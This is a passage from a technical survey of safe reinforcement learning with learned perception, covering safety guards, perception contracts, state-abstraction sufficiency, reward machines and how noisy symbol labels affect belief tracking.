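In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues called the four assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. In the published version, they called the first one strong, because there was no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within ε and no compelling evidence that such errors cover all the ways modern detectors fail. They kept it because safety cannot be guaranteed without some assumption about how vision fails, and because small errors in position are among the most common failures.

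A missed object is a different kind of failure. Suppose the detector gives an obstacle a probability of 0.45, just under the threshold. The obstacle doesn't appear on the list, so the guard has no distance to check and the car may accelerate towards it from any range. The first assumption requires a position for every object, and a miss violates it whatever the value of ε. Increasing the margin from 1 metre to 10 would make the car more cautious about the obstacles it detects but wouldn't protect against one it misses.

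Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but produce more false detections. These are usually less dangerous, but they can also break the second assumption. If a non-existent obstacle appears 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, no action passes the test, because the car needs 10 metres to stop. Another approach is to use earlier detections, since an obstacle that was there a tenth of a second ago is probably still there. Fulton and colleagues list object permanence among the properties that a vision system for control should have, but say that verifying such properties will require better tools.

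The braking rule also needs the car's speed, which a single image doesn't show. Hunt and colleagues assume separate sensors for the agent's speed and heading. That assumption is reasonable, but those sensors can err too, and the rule is more sensitive to speed than to position. If the car is travelling at 11 metres per second when the sensor reads 10, it needs 20.15 metres instead of 17.35, so the error uses up 2.8 metres of margin.

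A speedometer also doesn't measure the motion of other vehicles. IBM's patent proposes to infer what other objects may do from how their positions change from one step to the next, which magnifies small errors in position. If each position may be off by a metre and the images come half a second apart, the inferred speed may be off by 4 metres per second.

### Where a value for ε could come from

Testing the detector on many images and taking the largest error may underestimate ε, because a later image, such as one taken in fog, could produce a larger error. Tests can support a claim about how often errors exceed a metre, but the theorem's guarantee applies only if they never do.

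Sayan Mitra and colleagues have developed a more careful formulation called a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every relevant state, and under every environmental condition that the contract covers, the perception system's reading lies in M(x).
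- **Correctness:** for every reading in M(x), the controller keeps the vehicle within a set of states from which it can remain safe.

For a car 20 metres from an obstacle, M might contain all readings between 19 and 21 metres. This is the same as ε = 1, but a contract can be narrower at short range, where the detector is more accurate, and wider at long range. The contract also specifies the conditions it covers, such as daylight or light rain. A wider contract makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove, because the controller has to handle more readings.

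According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work on lane keeping verified correctness with program analysis but checked conformance only against data. The uncertainty that affected ε therefore remains, but engineers can look for the conditions in which a contract fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to build and refine contracts from data for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis can identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An airline could forbid automatic landings at those times, which is more practical than finding a single ε that holds in all light.

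A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle on the road doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) and Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it, starting from a reading and working out which states could have produced it. Miao and colleagues have the controller act as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. The braking rule does the same when it treats a reading of 18.5 metres as 17.5.

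They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. To learn which states could lie behind each reading, they trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. Three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios, with these results:

| Source of the controller's information | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
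|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Camera-based perception | 9 |
| Camera-based perception with correction | 42 |

The first two rows show that a state oracle can hide safety failures, because the controllers were safe in every scenario when given true values but unsafe in 45 of them when they relied on real detectors. The difference would be smaller in ordinary driving. Miao and colleagues chose to include five kinds of bad weather, and every unsafe run occurred in one of those, while the controllers using real detectors stayed safe in clear weather.

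The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. Miao and colleagues had proved that the corrected system is safe whenever the true state is among those inferred from the reading. They found that this condition had failed in the other 12 scenarios. On test data, the inferred set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%. Collecting more data would probably raise the figure, but Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data will face the same problem.

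Other recent methods have the same condition. *VISION-SLS* (2026), which plans a path and a controller together, kept a small simulated racing car safe in 100% of tests, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee still depends on a valid upper limit on the perception error.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, try to derive such a limit instead of assuming it. They consider flat objects of known shape, such as road signs, for which the laws of perspective determine the image a camera should capture from any position, so they can generate the correct image for every point on a fine grid of camera positions and angles. They measure the network's worst error on the grid, then add an allowance for positions between the grid points. For a road sign, the worst measured error was 375 millimetres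 and the allowance was 58 millimetres, for a limit of about 434 millimetres.

This is an advance on 2021, when Hunt and colleagues knew of no method, but the limit is large for a camera 0.35 to 1.5 metres from the sign. For a scale model of runway markings, seen from 1.2 to 4 metres, the limit was 2,033 millimetres. Typical errors were much smaller, with a median of 57 millimetres for the sign, but the worst case matters more than the median for a safety proof. A conventional geometric method achieved a median of 3.7 millimetres, but it returned no usable answer for about 16% of the positions, and some of its answers had the orientation badly wrong.

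The derivation is also weak because it requires the image to change by at most a fixed amount for each millimetre the camera moves. The images are black and white, so a pixel on the edge of the sign can flip after an arbitrarily small movement, which no fixed rate can account for. An extra allowance for flipped pixels might repair the proof, but it would increase the limit. Even then, the guarantee would apply only when the whole sign is visible and the number of corrupted pixels stays below a set maximum. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't cover a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting. No comparable guarantee exists for pedestrians, who are not flat and have no standard shape.

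### Four tasks without a violation

Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without the guard on four simple simulated tasks. In the first, called XO, the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols. In the second, a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In the third, the agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles.

The fourth, called pointmesses, gives the agent an incentive to break the rule. The agent earns reward by cleaning up messes on its way to a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes take its place, so the agent can earn more reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up the messes.

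The published results are medians over at least four training runs:

| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, PPO with guard | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, PPO with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Car following | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The 2020 preprint gives different figures for XO, with 7,500 violations for PPO and a final reward of 10.5 with or without the guard. The other three rows are the same. The guard therefore improves the final reward on XO only in the revision, but violations with the guard are zero in both versions.

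Those zeros are strong evidence that the guard works when the detector works correctly. PPO lost a point for each O it touched and still touched them thousands of times, so the penalty did not keep it safe during training. The car-following result shows that safety doesn't have to reduce reward. A crash ruins the reward in that task, and the guard prevents crashes before the agent has learned to avoid them.

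The experiments are a much weaker test of perception. The objects had a fixed size and a simple appearance, and the detector learned from pasted copies of the same pictures. Hunt and colleagues kept only the first block of a standard image-recognition network because the scenes were simple. The scenes included no fog or unfamiliar kinds of obstacle. A detector could produce zero violations in these experiments and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred on a street.

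Hunt and colleagues designed the pointmesses task so that the highest-scoring policy is unsafe. The guard prevented the agent from hitting obstacles, while PPO hit them thousands of times and still ended with a slightly lower reward than the guarded agent. Both agents struggled to learn the task. The experiment therefore shows that the guard blocks the exploit, but it doesn't test the guard on an agent that has learned to gain reward from the exploit.

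### What the guard does to learning

By treating the guard as part of the environment, Hunt and colleagues show that replacing some of an agent's actions need not distort what it learns. In this refined environment, proposing an unsafe action has the same effect as drawing a safe one at random. Every policy there corresponds to a safe policy in the original environment with the same expected reward. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2 in a state where accelerating is unsafe. The guard splits the 0.5 equally between the other two actions, so the corresponding safe policy coasts with probability 0.55 and brakes with 0.45.

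Theorem 2 in the published version follows from this. If one policy earns c more than another in the refined environment, its corresponding safe policy also earns c more than the other's in the original. By Theorem 3, the best policy in the refined environment corresponds to the best safe policy in the original. The agent can therefore pursue reward in the refined environment in the usual way.

Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will find the best policy. Theorem 2 in the preprint claimed that a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy once the guard is added. But the proof shows only that the two optima correspond. An algorithm that succeeds in one environment may fail in another, so the claim needs convergence in the refined environment, which deep reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO seldom guarantee.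 The published version makes the more modest claim.

The published theorems also require at least one permitted action in every state, since otherwise the guard has nothing to draw from. They treat the image as a complete state, so if the next event depends on a speed that the image doesn't show, the agent must receive that speed as well.

The theorems do not, however, require the detector to be accurate, because "safe" here means "permitted by the monitor". If the detector regularly mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the theorems compare only policies that avoid the shadow. A wide margin has a similar effect. A robot that must stay more than a metre from every obstacle can never pass through a doorway 2 metres wide. If the reward is in the next room, the best permitted policy will never collect it.

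## What a symbolic state must contain to determine the reward

A state oracle reports every variable in the specification correctly, but the reward may depend on something the specification leaves out. Fulton and colleagues give an example from the Atari game *Road Runner*, in which a bird must avoid a car and a coyote while picking up bird seed. A safety rule needs the positions of the bird, the car and the coyote. The seed affects only the score, so the rule omits it. Hunt and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the whole reward depends on the same symbols as the safety rule.

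### Seed on the left or on the right

Suppose the road forks, and a seed worth 1 lies on the left or the right branch with equal chance. The coyote is too close for the runner to turn back. A policy that receives the image can go where the seed is and earn 1 every time. A policy that receives only the three positions gets the same input in both cases, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. Its expected reward is

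½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

for every p. More training cannot raise this, and neither can a more accurate detector for the car.

The loss is exactly half because the seed's side is random and independent at each fork. If the seed stayed on one side for ten forks in a row, an agent could infer the side from its first reward, remember it, and collect an average of 9.5 seeds out of 10.

### When two situations can share a symbolic state

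The seed example breaks a general condition. As before, let σ(w) be the symbolic state that belongs to the world state w. The symbolic state is sufficient for the reward if any two world states w₁ and w₂ that share it agree on two things, for every action a:

1. The immediate reward is the same: r(w₁, a) = r(w₂, a).
2. Each next symbolic state z is equally likely: Σ p(w′ | w₁, a) = Σ p(w′ | w₂, a), where both sums run over the world states w′ with σ(w′) = z.

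The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives this condition under the names bisimulation and model-irrelevance abstraction.

The fork violates condition 1 because going left gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. Condition 2 covers features that affect the reward later. Suppose the coffee robot stands outside an office that is sometimes locked, and its symbols don't include whether the office is locked. Pushing the door gives no immediate reward in either case, but it leads to "at the office" only if the door is unlocked.

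The two conditions are enough because they make the same future reward achievable from w₁ and w₂. If the agent has one action left, condition 1 ensures that each action gives the same reward in both. If it has two left, the first action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same symbolic states with the same probabilities, and the reward for the last action depends only on the symbolic state. The argument extends to any number of steps, so a policy that receives only the symbols can achieve as much reward as one that receives the full state.

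### Keeping only the values or the best action

An agent often doesn't need all of this information. Li, Walsh and Littman compared five conditions of decreasing strictness in 2006, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the results. In the table, the value of an action is the expected return after taking it.

| What situations with the same symbolic state must share | Best policy computed on the symbols | Q-learning on the symbols |
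|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next-state probabilities | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under optimal play | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

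Keeping the best action isn't enough, because the best action in a state doesn't determine how much reward the agent can earn from there. Suppose the left branch of the road leads to a meadow with ten seeds straight ahead. The right branch has one seed along it and leads to a meadow with one seed straight ahead. Running straight on is best in both meadows, so the weakest condition allows them to share a symbolic state. Ignoring the discount, going left earns 10 and going right earns 2. But an agent that plans on the symbols has to assign both meadows the same value V, so it goes right, because 1 + V is more than V, and earns eight fewer seeds.

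Walsh and colleagues show how much the weaker conditions can shrink the state space. Their test world is a grid with a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, the last two of which each take d values. One action changes the colour, and it gives a lower reward the higher the colour already is. The symbols must include X, Y and the colour to preserve the value of every action, but only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, because changing the colour is never the best choice. With d = 100, keeping only X and Y reduces the 10,000 combinations of colour and counter at each position to one. Y can also be dropped if only the best action must be preserved, but planning on X alone then produces a suboptimal policy.

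To get this saving, a designer has to know which situations share the same optimal values, and finding those values means solving the task first. Walsh and colleagues call the time this takes "admittedly daunting", but justify it by reusing the result on later tasks.

### The cost of merging situations that are nearly alike

In practice, no two moments on a road are exactly alike, so a useful symbolic state has to merge situations that differ a little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, limit how much reward this can cost. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let two situations share a symbolic state only if the optimal value of each action differs between them by at most ε. (This ε is a difference in value, not a distance.) Let V*(s) be the value of the best policy, and V^σ(s) the value of the policy that is best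 according to the symbols. Then in every state s

V*(s) − V^σ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

1. Values computed on the symbols differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ), because an error of up to ε enters at each step and the discount shrinks the later ones.
2. The action that looks best on the symbols may be overrated by that amount, and the truly best action underrated by the same amount. One wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
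3. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and summing the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

If situations instead share a symbolic state when their rewards differ by at most ε, and their probabilities of reaching each next symbolic state also differ by at most ε, the limit is

V*(s) − V^σ(s) ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. At ε = 0 both limits are zero, which agrees with the exact results.

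These limits are informative only when ε is very small. With γ = 0.95, which Abel and colleagues use in their experiments, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20. The first limit is 800ε, so it exceeds 20 and rules nothing out once ε passes 0.025. With 100 states, the second rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.000013. For camera images, |S| is vastly larger, so ε would have to be even smaller. The proof counts one error per symbolic state and then replaces that count with |S|. A tighter version could keep the number of symbolic states, but with 100 of them ε would still have to be below about 0.000013. In the seed example, ε is at least 1, so both limits are uninformative.

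The experiments were more encouraging than the formulas, except in Taxi. In a random world with 100 states and many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly as ε grew. In Taxi, where the agent must carry passengers to their destinations on a grid, performance stayed high until ε was slightly above 0.02, then dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task's goal, because the agent earns no reward once the symbols omit a fact it needs to reach that goal. Errands such as fetching coffee have the same structure, so a designer who removes features one by one may see no loss until the robot fails completely.

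These results also concern a policy computed from a known model. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) examines the case where the agent has to learn the model through the symbols. If the merged situations are similar but not identical, what happens next can depend on which one the agent is in, and therefore on how it got there. The samples are then not guaranteed to be independent, so the usual proofs of efficient learning, which assume independence, no longer apply.

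### What a reward machine can and cannot restore

In the coffee errand, a symbolic state that contains only the robot's cell fails the sufficiency test. Adding the reward machine's state makes it sufficient.

This works because the trace records the visit to the coffee machine. Parac and colleagues require the labelling function to preserve enough information for the trace to determine the reward. Suppose a designer leaves out the proposition "at the coffee machine". One run from (4, 6) goes left to the coffee machine, right, then down twice to the office. Another goes down, up, then down twice. Both produce the same trace, four empty entries followed by "at the office", but the reward should be 1 for the first run and 0 for the second. No automaton can tell the two runs apart, however many states it has, because it always ends in the same state after the same trace.

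A reward machine for *Road Runner* has the same limitation. It can record every position the runner, the car and the coyote have had, but those positions don't depend on which side the seed is on. The designer has to add a proposition for which side the seed is on, and the machine then needs no memory at the fork.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which both the machine and the labelling function are unknown. Inferring both could spare a designer from choosing the propositions. However, the labelling function assigns a proposition to each state of a Markov decision process, so it cannot recover the seed if the state omits it.

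### Building the list by hand

A designer can quickly fix the problem in *Road Runner* by adding the seed's position, but for a household robot, someone has to decide which of the thousands of facts about a kitchen affect the reward. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) observe in *From Skills to Symbols* that a designer has almost always supplied at least the vocabulary of symbols. *Learning Portable Representations* describes this manual work as "requiring substantial effort and expertise".

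Each feature on the list then needs a perception map, which usually requires labelled examples. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers must build the labelling function by hand for each environment. Adding the seed to the symbols in *Road Runner* therefore means training a seed detector, even though the safety rule doesn't require one.

Checking that the list is complete is even harder, because the two conditions for sufficiency refer to the true rewards and transition probabilities. Jong and Stone point out that testing these conditions requires the true model of the environment, but an agent with that model would have little left to learn.

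Data can reveal a missing feature, but it needs careful interpretation. Suppose that in a log, going left from the same symbolic state sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. A missing feature would explain this, but so would chance. If the game placed the seed at random after the runner had chosen, the log would look the same and the three positions would be sufficient. A team could distinguish the two explanations by training one network to predict the reward from the image and another from the symbols. If the image gives better predictions, the symbolic state is missing something. If it doesn't, the symbolic state may still be incomplete, because the missing feature may matter only in situations that the log doesn't contain.

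A new task can also make the old list insufficient. If the next version of the game rewards the runner for luring the coyote under a falling rock, the symbols must include the rock. Walsh and colleagues propose to reduce this work by solving sample tasks and keeping every feature that is relevant to at least one of them. Their guarantees require many samples, and they acknowledge that the chosen features may not be enough if there are few samples or the new task is unusual.

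### The symbols that planning requires

Konidaris and colleagues replace the designer's judgement with a definition. Their agent already has a set of skills, such as "pick up the key", and each skill has a precondition, the set of states in which it can start. To check a plan of two skills from a set of starting states Z, the agent has to answer two questions:

- Does every state in Z satisfy the precondition of the first skill?
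- Does every state that the first skill could lead to from Z satisfy the precondition of the second?

For a longer plan, the agent must ask the second question again for each additional skill. Any correct test of whether a plan is certain to work must check these conditions, so the agent needs symbols for each skill's precondition and for the sets of states each skill can produce. Konidaris and colleagues prove that these symbols are sufficient and argue that they are also necessary.

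Their example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. If the robot has skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, four true-or-false symbols are enough. They represent whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key, and whether the lock is open. The same symbols are enough whether the robot is a dot on a small grid or a real machine with cameras and joints. They also built a physical robot that learned such symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know before it could pick up the bottle inside.

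This is the most principled way to choose which symbols to include, but the result depends on the skills. If the runner has a skill called "eat the seed on the left", its precondition is that there is a seed on the left, so the vocabulary includes the seed. If its only skills are "run left" and "run right", which work with or without a seed, their preconditions never mention it. The seed must then come from the goal, which Konidaris and colleagues treat as another skill that can start only in goal states. They extend the method to uncertain outcomes and expected reward, but someone still has to provide the skills. *Learning Portable Representations* adds that the learned symbols apply only to the task in which the agent learned them.

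### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked large pretrained models to suggest the vocabulary. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. They show the model photographs from a few demonstrations of a task and ask it for predicates, which are propositions with slots for objects, such as "no objects on top of (table)". The model proposes more than 100 predicates in most of their test domains. A search then adds one predicate at a time, keeping those that most improve planning on the demonstrations.

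When Athalye and colleagues skipped the search and kept every proposed predicate, the method failed entirely. When they let the vision-language model choose the subset, it selected redundant predicates, such as both "cooked" and "raw", and the method performed worse on new tasks. The full method also found useful predicates that nobody had listed. In a burger-making game, one of these was "hand empty", which allowed the planner to put down one object before picking up another. A vision-language model that planned directly from images failed to do this.

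On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, the method produced a correct plan in all 15 trials of a table-cleaning task and in 10 of 15 trials of a task with a juicer. The model that planned directly produced correct plans in 11 and 5 trials, respectively. Every failure of the full method on the robot occurred because the vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, misread a predicate, and none occurred because the vocabulary was inadequate. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

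People still supplied much of the vocabulary. Athalye and colleagues give the system the predicates that define the goal, the skills, and an unambiguous description of every relevant object, which they say can be time-consuming to write. They also assume that the robot can always see every object. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also take as given the predicates for the goal and for fixed properties such as colour. They warn that methods that rely only on a pretrained model may propose incomplete sets of predicates for unfamiliar tasks. In their method, a language model proposes how each skill changes a predicate, a classifier trains on the demonstrations, and its errors go back to the language model as feedback. Across seven domains, this method achieved two to four times the success rate of methods without such feedback.

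*ARM-FM* (2025) uses pretrained models to turn a plain-language task description into a reward machine, but according to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, it takes the labelling function from the environment's source code. They remove that dependence by using a language model to write the propositions and a vision-language model to identify which ones hold in each image. In three simulated domains, their agents succeeded more often than agents rewarded directly by vision-language models. The propositions come from the task description and a written account of the environment, so they can still omit a fact that affects the reward if neither text suggests it.

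A fixed vocabulary may also become incomplete as a robot meets new things. *SCOPE* (2026) therefore lets the agent add symbols as it explores, by identifying new objects and interacting with them to learn their properties. This suits a missing reward feature, because it does little harm to discover late that something was worth collecting, but it is risky when an object is dangerous, because the agent has to interact with the object to find out.

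### Listing only the hazards

Hunt and colleagues avoid most of this work because their method needs symbols only for the safety-relevant objects. They argue that encoding the reward in the symbols too is unnecessary, may require more labelled data, and ties the system to one reward structure. They are right about the bird seed. The network can learn to recognise the seed because doing so helps it earn reward, and a team could reuse the same hazard list for a version of the game that rewards something else.

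The hazard list still has to be complete, but the guard doesn't have to measure every hazard on it. For example, a drone without a wind sensor can allow for any wind up to some limit. Fulton and colleagues write that a model may leave open which of several things will happen but must be complete, so whoever writes the model has to know to include wind.

Suppose a new level of *Road Runner* contains land mines, and nobody adds them to the list. The monitor takes only the positions of the runner, the car and the coyote, so it permits a step onto a mine whenever those three positions are safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because "safe" in it refers only to the car and the coyote. Detecting the listed objects more accurately wouldn't prevent it either. A test on labelled images can reveal that a detector misses coyotes, but a detector that ignores every mine can still get a perfect score,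 because the mines aren't labelled.

The policy does receive the mine's pixels, and if stepping on a mine reduces the reward, it can learn to avoid mines. But it learns this by stepping on them, the kind of training the guard was meant to prevent. The guard can even cause an accident. Suppose the runner can move in four directions, there is a mine to its right, and the policy has learned to go left. If the coyote is just inside the safety margin on the left, the guard rejects the move and picks one of the other three directions at random, so it sends the runner onto the mine with probability 1/3.

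Omitting a reward feature is less serious than omitting a hazard, because the network can compensate for a missing feature and a low score gives a warning. A missing hazard may give no warning until the first accident. Methods for inventing predicates don't reliably find missing hazards, because they select predicates for their usefulness in planning. *ExoPredicator* (2025) scores a set of predicates by whether it leads to plans like the successful demonstrations with little computation. Athalye and colleagues' demonstrations also contain only successful actions. If no demonstration includes a mine, "mine ahead" is always false and adds nothing to the score, so the search leaves it out even if the vision-language model proposed it. A team could instead ask the model for possible hazards and keep them all, but it couldn't prove that the list was complete.

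Another approach is to treat every object as a hazard unless someone has declared it harmless. The guard would then keep the runner off the mines, provided the perception map detects unfamiliar objects. But it would also keep the runner away from the bird seed until someone gave the seed a symbol and a detector, so the designer would still have to list the objects that earn reward.

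## Following a task when the symbols are read with errors

Even with a complete vocabulary, a robot has to read each symbol from its sensors, and even an accurate sensor's reports can often be wrong. Parac and colleagues give an example using the coffee errand's grid, where two of the 108 cells serve coffee. The robot's coffee sensor reports coffee on 99% of visits to those two cells (its sensitivity) and reports no coffee on 99% of visits to the other 106 (its specificity). Yet when it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 0.65.

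This is because coffee is rare. If the robot visits every cell 100 times, the 200 visits to coffee cells produce 198 correct reports, while the 10,600 visits to other cells produce 106 false ones, so only 65% of the 304 reports are correct. The absence of a report is much more reliable, since the probability of coffee is then about 0.0002.

This calculation assumes that the robot is equally likely to be in any cell. If a trained robot ended a quarter of its steps at a coffee cell, 97% of the same sensor's reports would be correct. The reliability of a label therefore changes as the agent learns, even though the sensor stays the same.

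A wrong label also has a longer-lasting effect in a reward machine than in a braking rule. The braking rule takes a new distance at every step, so a bad reading can cause a crash but doesn't affect later decisions. A reward machine keeps its state from one step to the next. If a false report moves it from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee", the machine has no transition back, so the robot goes to the office without coffee and gets no reward.

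### The machine's state as a hidden variable

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the labels that determine the reward from the labels that the agent can read. The true labelling function L still drives the reward machine, and so determines the agent's reward, but the agent never receives L's output. Instead, the agent has an abstraction model, which can use the whole history of observations and actions to output a set of labels, a probability for each label or something else. This output may be wrong.

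They prove that this is a partially observable Markov decision process. Its hidden state is the pair (w, u), where w is the state of the world and u is the true state of the reward machine. After action a, the pair moves to (w′, u′) with probability

p(w′ | w, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(w, a, w′)), and 0 otherwise.

The agent's observation depends only on the world, so labelling errors matter only if they leave the agent uncertain about u. For example, a robot on the coffee errand can repeatedly misread the mail room without doing worse at its task.

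The abstraction model is not part of this process, and Li and colleagues prove that the choice of model does not affect the best achievable reward. The model computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so an ideal policy could ignore a bad model and work everything out from the raw observations. The proof does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find such a policy, so a good model can still determine whether the agent learns the task.

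True labels are different, because the simulator computes them from the full state of the world. If the agent also observes the full state, it can work out the labels itself, so receiving them doesn't raise the best achievable reward. If part of the state is hidden from the agent, true labels can raise that reward. Suppose the world is in one of two states that look identical and never change, and each state rewards a different action. Without labels, the agent can only guess, and it earns half the available reward on average. With a true label that names the state, it can earn the full reward from the second step on. An experiment that takes labels from the simulator in such a task may therefore produce a score that no agent could reach with its own sensors.

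### Three ways to track the machine

Since the reward depends on u, Li and colleagues give the policy an estimate of u along with the history. They compare three ways to compute it:

- **Trust each label.** The agent takes the most likely labels as true and moves the machine accordingly. They call this the naive method.
- **Update probabilities as if the labels were independent.** The agent keeps a belief b over the machine's states. If the abstraction model gives the set of labels ℓ the probability p(ℓ), the new belief in state u is the sum of b(v) · p(ℓ) over every old state v and set ℓ for which δ(v, ℓ) = u.
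- **Predict the machine's state from the whole history.** A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, takes the observations and actions so far and outputs a probability for each state of the machine. It learns this from past episodes in which the true machine state is known.

The running example is a robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. Four cells of its grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The robot has a fixed estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold, and the estimate for one of the pyrite cells is 0.6. A robot that trusts the most likely label therefore digs there once, moves its machine to "has gold" and carries the pyrite to the depot.

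The second method goes wrong at a cell with an estimate of 0.3. After one dig, the belief in "has gold" is 0.3, which is correct. After a second dig in the same place, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, and after k digs it is

1 − 0.7ᵏ.

After ten digs in the same cell, the update rule gives a probability of 0.97 that the agent has dug up gold. The correct value is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does. The rule treats the ten digs as if they were in ten different cells, each with its own 0.3 chance of gold.

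Li, Chen and colleagues showed in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier version of this work, that even perfect probabilities from the detector lead to the same mistake. Their household robot has three chores in a kitchen that it can't see into from outside. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, so the best possible estimate for each is 1/3 at every step the robot stays outside. After t steps outside, however, the update rule gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of having been done at some point, which is 0.98 after ten steps. The error comes entirely from how the rule combines the detector's outputs.

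### Facts that persist and errors that repeat

The coffee sensor shows what the right combination would be. Suppose the robot waits in a cell where the sensor has just reported coffee, and takes a second reading. The correct belief depends on why the sensor errs. If each false report is a random glitch, the second reading is new evidence. If something in the cell fools the sensor, such as a soup dispenser that looks like a coffee machine, the second reading will repeat the first and adds nothing. With a sensor that is 99% accurate and coffee in 2 of 108 cells, the beliefs are:

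| Assumption | One report | Two reports | One report, then silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels, as in the update rule | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| The cell never changes, and errors are random | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| The cell never changes, and errors repeat | 0.65 | 0.65 | Cannot happen |

The update rule is wrong under both realistic assumptions. It is overconfident if errors repeat, and too cautious after two reports if errors are random. It also can never lower the belief that the robot has coffee, because the reward machine has no transition from "has coffee" to "no coffee yet". The belief rises even without a report of coffee. If the robot stands in one cell for 500 steps and the sensor never reports coffee, the tiny probabilities added at each step bring the belief to 9%.

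Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, use the assumption in the second row. They keep one belief for each combination of cell and proposition and update it by Bayes' rule with each new measurement. Repeated visits then refine a single estimate instead of counting as new chances to find coffee. This works well for a small, fixed map, but it requires a separate entry for every place, and a continuous world has infinitely many. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, add that the method is unusable if the layout changes between episodes, since a cell's contents may then change too. The method would also become overconfident about the soup dispenser, because it counts every repeated mistake as new evidence.

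### Which method can be exactly right

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given the best possible abstraction model, it produces the correct probability of each machine state after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state of the world, because a perfect abstraction model can then return the true labels. Only the third method is consistent under partial observability.

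The naive method fails because it always picks one state of the machine. If the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the robot has gold, the correct belief is 0.5, but the naive method can only output 0 or 1.

The independent update can represent a belief of 0.5 but may be unable to lower it later. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with a 0.5 chance of gold and later sees a clear sign that the cell contained pyrite. The correct belief in "has gold" is 0.5 after the dig and 0 after the sign. Since the machine can't leave "has gold", the computed belief stays at 0.5 or more whatever the abstraction model outputs next. A lower probability from the model at the time of the dig wouldn't solve this, because the belief would then be too low at that point.

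The third method avoids both problems almost by definition, because the correct belief is a function of the history and the network's task is to compute that function. Consistency therefore means only that the method doesn't rule out the right answer. A network that has seen too few examples can still be badly wrong, and Li and colleagues warn that this could happen in tasks where some machine transitions are very rare.

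The method is also harder to reuse, because a network that predicts the state of one reward machine cannot be used for another. Each new errand therefore requires new training data, whereas a coffee detector can be used for every errand that involves coffee.

### A red light and a dirty kitchen

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the gold-mining grid and three harder simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drives along a road with a traffic light to pick up a package and then returns home. In the second, a robot must make sure the three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. In the third, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and drives into a portal. The colours come from a set of 18 and change in every episode.

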